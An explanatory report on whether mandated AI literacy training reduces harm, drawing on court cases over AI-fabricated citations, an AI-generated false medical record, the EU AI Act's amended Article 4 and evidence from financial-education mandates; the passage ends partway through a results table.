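# Does mandated AI literacy reduce harm? Evidence from finance, health, misinformation and workplace training

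## How is teaching people about AI supposed to reduce harm?

An AI literacy mandate is a legal duty to provide or attend teaching about artificial intelligence. AI literacy means the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. The best-known mandate is Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act. Lawmakers assume that people who understand AI will cause less harm with it and suffer less harm from it. They applied much the same reasoning to money, health and safety at work decades ago, so most of the evidence on whether such teaching reduces harm comes from outside AI.

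An Alabama lawsuit gives an idea of what the teaching has to achieve. Laurie Ibach and Mark Stewart sued their uncle over two family trusts in 2024, and appealed after a trial judge ruled that they had sued too late. Their lawyer, W. Perry Hall, relied on AI for much of the law in his opening brief. Justice McCool (2026), in *Laurie Ibach and Mark Stewart v. Bruce Stewart*, wrote for the Alabama Supreme Court that the brief cited cases that do not exist and quoted passages that do not appear in the real ones. The uncle's lawyers had already pointed this out, and Hall had responded in a footnote to his reply brief. He blamed an AI research tool for two misquoted articles, accepted full responsibility and promised, "The mistake will not recur." The next sentence cited two more cases that do not exist. The court dismissed the appeal, ordered Hall to pay $17,200 towards the uncle's legal costs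 and referred him to the state bar.

Ignorance might explain the opening brief but not the reply, because by then Hall knew that AI tools get quotations wrong and had said so in writing to the state's highest court. One justice found the lapse hard to imagine unless Hall had used AI to write the apology too. A course on AI's tendency to make things up would have covered what he already knew. Training would have had to change what he did in the hours before filing, when the brief looked finished and somebody still needed to look up every citation.

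### Accepting too much and accepting too little

Researchers call Hall's error over-reliance, which means accepting AI output that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole they have the expertise to see. Under-reliance means rejecting AI output that is right, as when a pharmacist overrides a correct warning about two drugs because last week's warning was false.

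Both terms describe what people do, and one reason they do it is automation bias, a tendency to defer to a machine's advice and neglect evidence against it. For example, a clerk might have a hospital letter about tonsillitis open on the screen and still approve an AI summary of it that reports heart disease. People can also over-rely on AI without this bias, for instance when they have forty summaries to approve before lunch.

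To see how common over-reliance is, Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models sort 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported AI failures. Cases of over-reliance rose as AI spread and made up a sustained share of the total. The database includes only failures that people noticed and reported, so the counts are weak evidence of the true rate.

Over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) and under-reliance (rejecting right ones) should be measured separately, because a course can easily reduce one while increasing the other. In a hypothetical example, an AI tool gives a worker 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. Before the course, the worker accepts 78 of the right answers and 17 of the wrong ones. After a course full of alarming stories, the worker accepts 50 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Over-reliance has fallen from 17 cases to 10, and the course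 would look like a success if only this figure were reported. But under-reliance has risen from 2 cases to 30, because the worker has mostly become more suspicious of every answer. The change may still be worthwhile if a wrongly rejected answer wastes five minutes and a wrongly accepted one leads to a lawsuit.

A course should aim for appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses a definition that requires a person to tell right AI advice from wrong and to act on the difference. Most teaching focuses on the first requirement, but the failure in Hall's reply brief was in the second.

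### The chain from duty to harm

For a literacy mandate to reduce harm, six things have to happen in order:

1. The duty leads an organisation to put on a course that fits the work.
2. The person attends the course and finishes it.
3. The person learns what it teaches.
4. The person still remembers the lesson weeks or months later.
5. The person acts on it at the moment when the AI is wrong.
6. That act prevents a harm that would otherwise have happened.

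Every step depends on all the earlier ones, so losses along the way multiply. And the chain can break anywhere.

AI training can fail to reduce harm because it covers the wrong tool. Commonwealth Bank in Australia trained its customer service staff on Microsoft's Copilot, which they used internally, but gave them no specific training on public chatbots, according to SmartCompany's *CBA Employee's ChatGPT Error Connects Customers to Wrong Business* (2025). An employee looking for the phone number of Secretlab, which makes gaming chairs, asked the public version of ChatGPT and passed on the number of Secret Lab, a game studio in Tasmania. The studio's co-founder counted more than 60 misdirected calls over some months, and the studio had to plan a change of number. Secret Lab's *CBA has been naughty, and too reliant on their AI boyfriend* reports that bank staff repeated the query during the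 investigation, apparently on a personal phone. The co-founder told SmartCompany that the complaints specialist had offered the matching answer as a sign that all was well. The bank called the use of the tool a mistake and said it had taken steps. Nobody at the studio had used the chatbot, so improving their own AI literacy would not have prevented the calls.

Attendance is the easiest step to enforce, but it proves the least, because it shows only that someone was present. In May 2026, a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer who had filed AI-generated citations without checking them to take a course on generative AI in legal work and submit proof that she had attended (Bloomberg Law, *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge*, 2026).

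A person can know a subject and still lack the one fact that matters. In 2025 the Chicago Housing Authority was fighting a $24 million verdict over lead paint, and its lawyers cited an Illinois precedent that ChatGPT had invented. The partner responsible had published an article on the ethics of AI in the legal profession, according to the legal news site Above the Law. Yet *Fake Law, Real Trouble*, a commentary by the law firm HeplerBroom, reports that she told the judge she had not checked the precedent because she did not think ChatGPT could invent one. Her firm fired her, updated its AI policies and re-educated its staff, The Real Deal (2025) reported. A colleague had also signed off on the motion, and the judge ordered him to pay $10,000 and the firm $49,500, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit*.

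Court records contain less evidence of people forgetting what they were taught, but forgetting may matter more as AI improves. Weekly errors remind people of the lesson, but a tool that is wrong only once a year probably won't remind them often enough.

Knowledge and rules can still fail to change what people do. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that a partner at Butler Snow, a large American law firm, put citations invented by ChatGPT into a court filing although the firm's policy prohibited that use of AI. The judge, quoted by McCool, wrote that every lawyer knows citing fake cases is a terrible decision. A course also doesn't change the other incentives to rely on a machine that Ibrahim and colleagues identify, such as saving time and reducing workload.

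An English medical practice came closer still to getting it right. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, tells of a healthy man in his twenties who received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis. An AI summary in his record gave him type 2 diabetes and probable angina, and named the source of the letter as "Health Hospital" in "Health City". By the health service's account, the member of staff who reviewed the summary spotted the mistake and began to correct it, got distracted, and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. It is hard to say what more a course could have done for that reviewer. The knowledge was there and the reviewer used it, and the false record went into the file anyway. (A nurse caught it at a blood test the day after the man opened the letter.)

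The last link fails when acting correctly would not have changed the outcome. Will Sellers, one of the Alabama justices, thought that dismissal punished the clients for their lawyer's conduct, but he would have ruled against them anyway because he saw no error in the trial judge's decision. If he was right about the law, even a perfectly careful lawyer would have lost the appeal. Care would still have prevented other harms, saving the uncle $17,200 and the court a great deal of work. The other justices did not decide whether the trial judge had erred.

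### What counts as evidence that a course worked

Evaluators can measure a course's results at any of several points along the chain, and the further along they measure, the more the result is worth. For lawyers who use AI, the ranking looks like this, from weakest to strongest:

| Outcome | How to measure it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A quiz asks whether a chatbot can invent a court case | Whether anyone thinks of this while working |
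| Intention | Lawyers say that they will check every citation | Whether they do |
| Observed behaviour | An auditor looks up the citations in a sample of filed briefs | Whether the mistakes would have hurt anyone |
| Measured harm | Dismissed appeals, sanctions, opponents' wasted fees | Little, if the comparison is fair |

Hall's footnote would have scored fairly well on the first two rows. Quizzes make a course look more effective than it is, because asking whether an answer is false puts people on guard, and nobody asks them that at work. Most quizzes also come on the last day, before anyone has had time to forget.

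Self-rated confidence is a weaker measure than a quiz score. It can rise when skill doesn't, and people who feel sure they can spot errors may check less. Trust ratings have a similar flaw. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust it highly because it tends to agree with them, so a trust score doesn't show whether they accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

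Observed behaviour is much better evidence, though most of it comes from experiments. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. People in a study also know they are being watched. Auditing real work avoids that problem but is expensive. After its embarrassment, Butler Snow hired another firm to check its lawyers' past filings, and 28 attorneys reviewed more than 2,400 citations.

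The laws are meant to reduce harm, but harm is the hardest outcome to study because serious cases are rare. Suppose that one employee in a hundred causes a serious AI error each year and that a course prevents a tenth of these errors. Over a year, an evaluator would expect 90 errors among 10,000 trained staff and 100 among 10,000 untrained staff. But even if the course had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap of 14 or more about one time in three. A trial of 20,000 people therefore could not reliably distinguish this course from a useless one, so evaluators measure behaviour instead.

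### How researchers make the comparison

To measure a course's effect on any outcome, researchers have to compare people who took it with people who didn't. Comparing volunteers with everyone else is unreliable, since people who sign up for a course on AI errors are probably more careful to begin with. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people or groups to teaching or no teaching at random, so that later differences can come only from the teaching or from chance. A natural experiment uses a law or event that affected some people but not others who were otherwise similar. If one state starts to require a course and its neighbour doesn't, researchers can compare how the two change afterwards. They then have to argue that no other change affected only one of the states, an assumption that a randomised trial doesn't need.

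Studies measure different things, so researchers often convert results into standard deviations by dividing the difference between the groups by the usual spread of the outcome. Suppose trained staff find an average of 12 out of 20 errors planted in AI-written letters, untrained staff find 11, and scores typically spread about 5 either side of the average. The effect size is (12 − 11) / 5 = 0.2 standard deviations. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the average trained person scores higher than about 58 per cent of the untrained group, compared with 50 per cent if training had no effect. The conversion makes the size of effects comparable, but not the importance of the outcomes, so an effect of 0.5 on a quiz may well be worth less than one of 0.1 on errors at work.

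Effects also fade. If the same staff take the test again six months later and the trained group leads by only a quarter of an error, the effect has dropped from 0.2 to 0.05. The trained staff may have forgotten what they learned, or the untrained staff may have caught up by running into AI's mistakes. A study that ended on the last day of the course would have reported an effect four times as large as the one at six months.

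### Three questions that sound like one

Arguments about literacy mandates often go wrong because some people are asking whether a good course works and others whether a mandate works as delivered. A trial with skilled teachers and willing learners can answer the first question. A positive result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a mandate would work, because a legal duty also brings in people who don't want to be there and employers who buy the cheapest course that satisfies the regulator. A mandate's failure also doesn't show that good courses don't work, since the courses people took may have been bad.

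Even a mandate that works may be a poor use of money if an alternative would reduce harm more at the same cost. The Alabama court barred Hall from filing anything there unless another lawyer in good standing also signs it, instead of sending him on a course. That safeguard doesn't depend on what Hall has learned. The judge in Maine ordered the course and also told the lawyer to set up clear procedures at her firm to prevent a repeat. If that firm never files another fake citation, nobody will know whether the course or the procedures made the difference. An employer with 10,000 staff faces the same choice on a larger scale. One hour of training for each of them takes 10,000 working hours, enough to employ five or six people for a year to check AI output before it reaches a customer. A trial that compares the course with no course won't show which option would reduce harm more.

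## What must AI providers and deployers do under literacy laws?

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of AI systems to help their staff understand AI, but since July 2026 it has expressly not required them to bring anyone up to a particular level. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything except personal, non-professional purposes. For example, a software company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants is a provider, and a supermarket that uses the tool is a deployer.

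Under the Act's full definition, AI literacy allows providers, deployers and affected persons "to make an informed deployment of AI systems" and to become aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. Affected persons are people on whom an organisation uses AI, such as the job applicant. The definition doesn't mention checking AI's answers. Hall, the Alabama lawyer, was aware of what could go wrong when he filed his reply brief.

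### From ensuring literacy to supporting it

From 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that wording. The measures must now "support the development of AI literacy", and a new sentence adds that organisations need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. Under both versions, the measures must take account of what staff already know, the setting in which they will use AI and the people they will use it on. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows both wordings.

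Lawyers distinguish a duty of result from a duty of effort. Someone who owes a result is in breach if it doesn't happen, however hard they tried. For example, the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. Someone who owes effort is in breach only if they didn't try properly. A doctor, for instance, usually owes a patient competent care, not a cure. The old Article 4 imposed a duty of effort, requiring organisations to do their best to reach a sufficient level of AI literacy. The new version still requires effort but no longer sets a level to reach.

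Suppose an insurer gives 200 claims handlers a half-day course on the AI tool that summarises its files. Afterwards, 120 of them still can't pick out a summary that contradicts the letter it is based on. A duty of result would put the insurer in breach. Under the first version of Article 4, a regulator could have asked whether half a day was the best the insurer could do. Under the second version, the insurer has probably complied, because a suitable course supports learning even if many people don't learn from it. An insurer that bought a generic video on the history of computing would be in a weaker position, because the video would not cover the tool or the handlers' work.

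The two versions of the article may differ less in practice than in wording. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a Q&A that the National Law Review dates to 7 May 2025, explained the first version. It told companies that they didn't have to measure what employees knew or obtain certificates. They should at least give their people a general understanding of AI, consider whether they were a provider or a deployer, consider the risks of their particular systems, and base their teaching on that analysis. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, the German regulator's guidance on the amended article, sets out much the same steps and adds that teaching should keep up with new developments. A firm that followed the 2025 advice therefore has little to change, but it no longer risks a regulator or court deciding what "sufficient" meant and finding that its staff fell short.

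### How the duty survived

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed removing this duty from companies. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to make the Act easier and cheaper to follow. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the texts, gives the proposed wording of Article 4. The Commission and national governments would have had to "encourage" providers and deployers to train their staff, but the article would have placed no duty on the companies themselves.

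The European Commission justified its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on the grounds that one rule could not suit every kind of provider and deployer, which made the duty "ineffective". It also cited the burden on smaller enterprises and argued that AI literacy should be a strategic priority whether or not the law required it.

The Commission based its claim that the duty was ineffective on "experience shared by stakeholders", which is thin evidence. The duty had applied for less than ten months, and national authorities were not due to start supervising it until the following August. The Commission also did not carry out an impact assessment. It described the whole package as technical, with no policy options that anyone could meaningfully test and compare. But requiring firms to train people and encouraging them to do so are two policy options,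 and comparing them would have been useful. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, notes that some stakeholders disputed the "technical" label. The Commission's own guidelines call for an assessment whenever it has a choice between alternative policies.

Niestadt reports the Commission's estimate that its changes to the AI Act could save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, with the literacy change accounting for €222.75 million, more than half. This is money businesses would no longer have to spend, but nobody had estimated how much harm the training prevented, so it is unclear whether the spending was wasteful. Lawmakers kept a softer duty and so gave up some unknown part of the saving. The Commission made much of its case on behalf of small firms, but according to Niestadt's account of the consultation, those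 firms had asked for more support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than legal changes.

Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecoms companies, supported the literacy proposal, as did ACT, an app industry association. ACT's *Digital Omnibus Position Paper* (2026) welcomed a move away from "vague, horizontal obligations" and argued that practical training materials could achieve more than an ill-defined duty, particularly in small firms without compliance teams. But ACT wanted organisations to remain responsible for making sure their people understood the technology.

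On the other side, the consumer organisation BEUC objected to reversing the duty, and the Standing Committee of European Doctors wanted the law to keep requiring providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Niestadt reports that the EU's data protection authorities also opposed the change. When they announced their joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) accepted the aim of simplifying the Act but warned that simplification must not lower the protection of fundamental rights.

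The Commission can only propose a law like this one, and Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have to agree on the text. Parliament opposed dropping the company duty and proposed keeping it in proportion to what each organisation does, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Council settled its negotiating mandate on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees adopted their joint report five days later. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The law came into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force*.

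The final text weakens the duty on companies and adds one for public authorities. The Commission and national governments must support organisations' efforts, especially those of small firms, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which coordinates national authorities, must adopt recommendations that include common objectives. In explaining the final text, lawmakers dropped the word "ineffective" and wrote instead that "stringent obligations" would not suit every organisation, but they kept the argument about burden. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) called the outcome welcome and pragmatic, though AI Campus offers AI courses and so has an interest in keeping the duty.

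### Whom the duty covers

Article 4 covers an organisation's own staff and others who operate or use AI on its behalf. The Commission says the second group may include contractors, service providers and clients. Public bodies have the same duty as companies, and the Bundesnetzagentur applies it to organisations of every size and sector, including those that only use chatbots. According to the Commission, a company whose employees write advertisements or translate texts with ChatGPT must tell them about specific risks such as hallucination, where AI makes things up.

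Whether the law covers such ordinary uses is disputed. Cabral (2025), in an analysis of the original Article 4, notes that the definition of AI literacy refers to people's "respective rights and obligations" under the Act. For many everyday AI systems, the Act places no other obligations on providers and deployers and gives no rights to the people affected. Cabral concludes that the definition can't be applied to these systems, and so neither can Article 4, which depends on it. The Commission and the Bundesnetzagentur disagree, and a firm that wants to be safe will follow their reading. That reading also fits the wording of Article 4 better, since the article refers to AI systems in general, but lawmakers didn't change the definition in 2026, so the gap Cabral found remains.

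Article 4 does not cover consumers. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash at home is not a deployer, and the company that supplies the chatbot must support the AI literacy of its own staff but not of its users. Most other people affected by AI systems are also outside the duty. The definition of AI literacy mentions them, but Article 4 only requires organisations to consider them when planning staff training. If the English medical practice that saved a false diagnosis had been in the EU, its staff would have been entitled to support with AI literacy, but the patient would not. The Commission argues that Article 4 protects affected persons indirectly, because trained staff will apply the rest of the Act properly. The protection of the people with the most to lose therefore depends on whether staff learn from the training and act on it.

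Other parts of the Act give some affected people information, but not teaching. Employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace. Deployers will also have to tell people when certain high-risk systems make or help make decisions about them. A rejected loan applicant would learn that AI had played a part, but not how to spot or challenge its mistakes.

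### The stricter duty for high-risk systems

The Act covers two main kinds of high-risk system. The first is AI for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. The second is AI that helps keep people safe in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys. Under Article 26, deployers of either kind must assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

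This is much closer to a duty of result than Article 4. A deployer can't comply merely by offering a course, because the person in charge of oversight has to have the competence. Article 26 also covers things that no course can supply. A bank clerk who recognises that the AI has wrongly refused a loan needs the authority to overturn the refusal, and probably enough time to read the file. The distracted reviewer at the English practice seems to have been short of support and not of knowledge. (Article 14 adds a matching duty on providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them.)

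The stricter duty has not started. The amending law delayed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national oversight arrangements were running late, which had made compliance harder than expected.

Even after the high-risk rules start to apply, they will cover a system that was already on the market or in service before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer using a recruitment tool from 2026 could keep using it past December 2027 without owing the Article 26 duty, as long as the tool stays essentially the same. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Until these dates, Article 4 is the AI Act's only general training duty in force, and it applies in the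 same words to a hospital's triage software and a florist's chatbot.

### Supervision and fines

National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products follow EU rules, supervise Article 4. Under the Commission's timetable, they were due to start on 2 August 2026, eighteen months after the duty began to apply. The stronger wording was removed six days before that date, so it was never regularly supervised. Its record therefore can't show what an enforced duty to ensure literacy would have achieved.

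Commercial guides disagree about the fines. One by Annexa puts breaches of Article 4 under Article 99(4), with fines of up to €7.5 million or 1.5 per cent of global turnover. The text of Article 99 doesn't support this. It has three tiers of fines for the organisations that the Act regulates:

| Breach | Maximum fine for a company |
|---|---|
| Using or selling AI for a banned practice (Article 99(3)) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
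| Breaking a listed duty, including the deployer duties in Article 26 (Article 99(4)) | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request (Article 99(5)) | €7.5 million or 1% |

Each tier of fines in the Act has a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover. The maximum fine is the higher of the two for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones, so a small firm with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000 for breaking Article 26. Article 4 isn't in any of the tiers, so the Act itself sets no fine for a firm that admits it did nothing to comply. But a large company that invents training records when a regulator asks for them risks a maximum fine of €7.5 million or more.

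Article 4 can still be enforced. Article 99(1) requires each member state to set penalties or other enforcement measures for any infringement of the Act, which can include fines, warnings and non-monetary measures. The consequences of ignoring Article 4 therefore depend on national law and may differ between countries. The Commission expects authorities to respond proportionately and thinks a penalty is more likely where there is proof that missing training or guidance led to an incident. Member states must report their fines under the Act to the Commission every year, which should eventually give researchers data on enforcement.

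A person who suffers harm can also sue under national law, although the Act itself gives nobody a right to compensation. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, particularly if harm results. In countries with mild penalties, the risk of a lawsuit may be a stronger reason for firms to take training seriously.

### What organisations do to comply

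The official guidance leaves organisations much freedom. The Bundesnetzagentur accepts self-study, workshops and longer courses, whether internal or external, and doesn't require an external certificate or a special AI officer. It recommends recording the type, content and length of the teaching and who took part. Such records would prove the first two links in the chain, that a course took place and that people attended it. The regulator also advises organisations to check regularly whether their measures have met their objectives. An employer could do this by planting errors in AI output and counting how many its staff catch, though the law doesn't require any such test.

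Under the original wording, the Commission warned that asking staff to read an AI system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient" in many cases. It thought that people with a degree or experience in AI development would normally need no more teaching, though their employer should still ask whether they know the risks of its own systems and the legal and ethical issues. This presumption is generous, because someone can know how a model works and still not check its output.

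The Commission's arrangements for its own staff show what a large employer can offer. Its training platform has separate packages for general staff, managers and developers, with courses graded as essential, highly recommended or recommended. An internal website has learning material for each AI tool available to all staff. Employees can also attend regular question-and-answer sessions or put questions to AI experts in an internal network. These measures would guard against a mistake like Commonwealth Bank's only if staff don't use tools that the website doesn't cover.

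For other organisations, the main official source is the Commission's online repository of literacy practices. *Helping citizens understand AI*, from data.europa.eu, reports that the Commission collected these practices through two surveys and published a summary report. The entries come from public and private organisations of different sizes. Some teach developers separately from administrators and lawyers, and some also teach suppliers, partners and clients.

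The repository is useful to employers who need ideas, but it is poor evidence of how firms in general comply, because organisations put themselves forward and those with something to show are likely to be over-represented. The Commission checks entries for transparency and reliability, but states that publishing them implies neither endorsement nor evaluation. Copying an entry doesn't guarantee compliance, and a course's inclusion doesn't show that it reduces mistakes.

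### Mandates outside the EU

Some authorities elsewhere specify how much teaching is required or who must take it. Beijing's education commission requires the city's primary and secondary schools to teach pupils about AI for at least eight class hours a year, starting in autumn 2025. Schools can teach AI as a separate subject or within others, such as science. This requirement reaches future consumers and affected persons whom Article 4 leaves out.

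Texas House Bill 3512, in effect since September 2025, requires state and local government staff who use a computer for at least a quarter of their duties to complete AI training every year. The state's Department of Information Resources certifies the courses. Officials can check compliance from a list of names and completion dates, which is far easier than deciding whether a German firm has done enough to "support the development" of literacy.

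## Do financial education mandates change what people do with money?

Lawmakers have required financial education for far longer than AI education. Some American states had personal finance mandates for schools by the late 1950s, and economists have compared the finances of people who left school before and after the mandates began. Researchers have also run dozens of randomised trials of financial courses. The courses improve financial behaviour slightly on average, but the evidence on mandates is mixed. Full-semester school courses seem to help a little, while lessons taught within other subjects have shown no clear benefit in recent years. A counselling requirement in Chicago reduced loan defaults, but mainly by driving lenders away.

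### How much teaching changes behaviour

Two large reviews of the research seem to contradict each other. *Financial Literacy, Financial Education and Downstream Financial Behaviors* (Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer, 2013) combined 201 studies. In 90 of them, researchers looked at what people did after being taught about finance, such as whether they saved, planned for retirement or paid avoidable fees. The teaching explained about 0.1 per cent of the variation in behaviour. In the 15 studies that assigned people at random, the effect was even smaller and could have been zero.

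The other 111 studies involved no teaching. Researchers tested people's financial knowledge and compared their scores with their behaviour. The scores explained 1.8 per cent of the variation in behaviour, about sixteen times as much as teaching did. A lawmaker who saw only these studies would greatly overestimate how much a course changes behaviour.

Fernandes and colleagues suspected that other traits explained why people with higher financial literacy scores handled money better. In their survey of 543 American adults, people with higher scores did better on all five financial behaviours measured. But once the researchers controlled for four traits, including a habit of planning ahead with money and confidence in finding financial information, scores clearly predicted only one of the five. A course can explain compound interest in an afternoon, but it is unlikely to make an impulsive spender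 plan ahead. An employer who notices that staff who know a lot about AI make fewer mistakes with it could likewise be wrong to credit their knowledge.

Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues (2020), in *Financial Education Affects Financial Knowledge and Downstream Behaviors*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They combined 76 trials, all randomised, with more than 160,000 participants. Financial education raised knowledge test scores by 0.20 standard deviations and improved financial behaviour by 0.10.

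The two reviews look further apart than they are because they use different units. The share of variation explained is the square of a correlation, and squaring a small number makes it tiny. Suppose that half the people in a trial take a course and 55 per cent of them build up emergency savings, compared with 50 per cent of the rest. The effect is 0.1 standard deviations, yet the course explains only a quarter of one per cent of the variation in who saves. In standard deviations, the two sets of results are:

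| Outcome | Fernandes and colleagues | Kaiser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, all studies of teaching | 0.06 | Randomised trials only |
| Behaviour, randomised trials | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Knowledge | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The two reviews still disagree about the randomised trials. Kaiser and colleagues had 64 that measured behaviour, against 13 in the earlier review by Fernandes and colleagues. When they added the new trials but kept the earlier method, the estimate rose from 0.018 to 0.065. The rest of the increase, to 0.10, comes from a different assumption. Fernandes and colleagues treated every programme as having the same true effect, which gives the largest trials most of the weight. Kaiser and colleagues allowed the true effect to vary between programmes, so smaller trials counted for more.

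The programmes range from a brochure to months of classes, so the assumption that they share a single true effect is hard to defend. Kaiser and colleagues estimate that at least 86 per cent of the variation between trials reflects real differences rather than chance. But giving small trials extra weight is risky if journals publish them mainly when they succeed, and Fernandes and colleagues did find larger effects in smaller studies. Kaiser and colleagues corrected for this and still found a positive effect. Their estimate is the better one, though the more cautious method gives a figure as low as 0.065 from the same trials.

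In practice, an effect of 0.10 would mean about five extra savers for every 100 people taught, if half of them would have saved anyway. The earlier review's estimate for randomised trials would mean about one. Twenty of the papers reported costs, which averaged about $60 a participant, so each extra saver would cost roughly $1,200. The true price may be higher, because the papers that reported costs also found smaller effects. (Kaiser and colleagues present the $60 as the price of a fifth of a standard deviation, but that is the gain in knowledge. Behaviour improved by half as much.)

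Even these estimates may overstate how well the courses work. Few researchers could check bank or credit records, so most relied on what participants told them. Someone who has just taken a course on saving knows which answer the researcher hopes to hear. Half of the results were also measured within about six months of the teaching, before any effect had much time to fade.

### Whether compulsory courses do worse

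A mandate brings in people who would never have signed up, which may change how well a course works. In *Does Financial Education Impact Financial Literacy and Financial Behavior*, Kaiser and Menkhoff (2017) reviewed 126 evaluations, some of them randomised, and compared compulsory courses with voluntary ones. On average, the courses improved knowledge by 0.26 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.09. The effect on behaviour was 0.074 lower for compulsory courses than for voluntary ones that were otherwise similar, for example in weekly hours and participants' income. This would leave a typical compulsory course with an effect of 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

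Kaiser and Menkhoff call the finding tentative, with good reason. Courses were not randomly assigned to be compulsory or voluntary, so the two groups may differ in ways that no reviewer recorded, such as teacher quality. Only 96 of the 126 evaluations could be classified by whether the course was compulsory or voluntary. In randomised trials alone, the gap was about the same size, but the statistical evidence for it was weaker.

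Fernandes and colleagues found no difference between courses people chose and courses imposed on them. But they had only six studies of chosen courses to compare with 37 of imposed ones, so they could easily have missed a gap of this size.

The effect of making a course compulsory also depends on the behaviour it targets. Compulsory courses did about as well as voluntary ones in studies of saving but clearly worse in studies of borrowing, where the gap was widest for people on low incomes. Borrowing was hard to change with any kind of course, and the average effect was only 0.02. This is discouraging because an expensive loan can harm a poor household more than a missed chance to save, and such loans are a large part of what financial mandates are meant to prevent.

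### School mandates in the United States

American states introduced school mandates at different times, which gives economists a natural experiment. They compare the finances of people who finished school just before and just after a state's mandate began, then subtract the change over the same years in states without a mandate. If credit scores rose by 5 points in the mandate state and by 3 points elsewhere, the estimated effect is 2 points.

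Cole, Paulson and Shastry (2016), in *High School Curriculum and Financial Outcomes*, studied the mandates that states introduced between 1957 and 1982 and found no effect on people's later finances. Kaiser and colleagues' explanation is that many of these mandates didn't require a course, and students instead heard a single lecture from someone who worked at a bank.

Bernheim, Garrett and Maki had earlier found that the same mandates improved people's investing. But they did not account for permanent differences between states, so some of the apparent gain may come from states whose residents were always richer or thriftier. Cole and colleagues did account for these differences. They also found that requiring more mathematics raised investment income, improved credit management and reduced foreclosures. School requirements can therefore affect people's finances decades later, even if these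 lessons about money did not.

Later mandates have a better record. In *Financial Education and the Debt Behavior of the Young*, Brown, Grigsby and colleagues (2016) used credit reports from 1999 to 2014 to study changes in graduation requirements in the late 1990s and 2000s. Young people who had to study personal finance relied less on debt other than student loans and were better at repaying what they owed. Studying more mathematics helped here too.

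The economist Carly Urban and co-authors also found higher credit scores and fewer defaults after mandates. *The Effects of Financial Education on Student Loan Amounts* (Collins, Stoddard and Urban, 2016) describes the research on credit as mixed, but suggests that mandates can produce these gains when the courses are rigorous. Other studies in Kaiser and colleagues' summary link mandates to cheaper student borrowing, better student loan repayment and less use of payday lenders. Urban co-wrote several of the favourable studies and that summary, so it helps that Brown and colleagues reached a similar result separately.

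In *Does State-mandated Financial Education Affect Financial Well-being?*, Burke, Collins and Urban (2023) used a 0-to-100 survey scale of how secure people feel about money. Mandates of all kinds raised the average score by 0.75 to 0.80 points, according to *Do Required Personal Finance Classes Work?*, a summary on the economics blog Economist Writing Every Day. Men and people who had been to college gained the most. The score fell among people who left education after high school. They were more likely to say, for instance, that they would never have the things they wanted because of money. The lessons may have made their expectations more realistic, but there was no sign that their finances improved.

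All these studies combine different kinds of mandate, which Collins and Urban (2025) separated in *The Devil Is in the Details*. Five states (Utah, Missouri, Tennessee, Virginia and Alabama) began to require a standalone, semester-long course between 2008 and 2017. Ten others required schools to teach the content but let them include it in an existing class, such as economics or mathematics. Collins and Urban compared people aged 22 to 34 in each group of states with those in 13 states and the District of Columbia, which had no such requirement.

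| Outcome | Standalone course | Content within another class |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score (average 660) | +2.0 points | −0.2 points |
| Share with a "subprime" score, below 600 (average 31%) | −1.2 percentage points | No change |
| Feeling of financial security (0 to 100) | +1.9 points | +0.3 points |
| Savings, spending and debt (0 to 100) | +1.6 points | −0.2 points |

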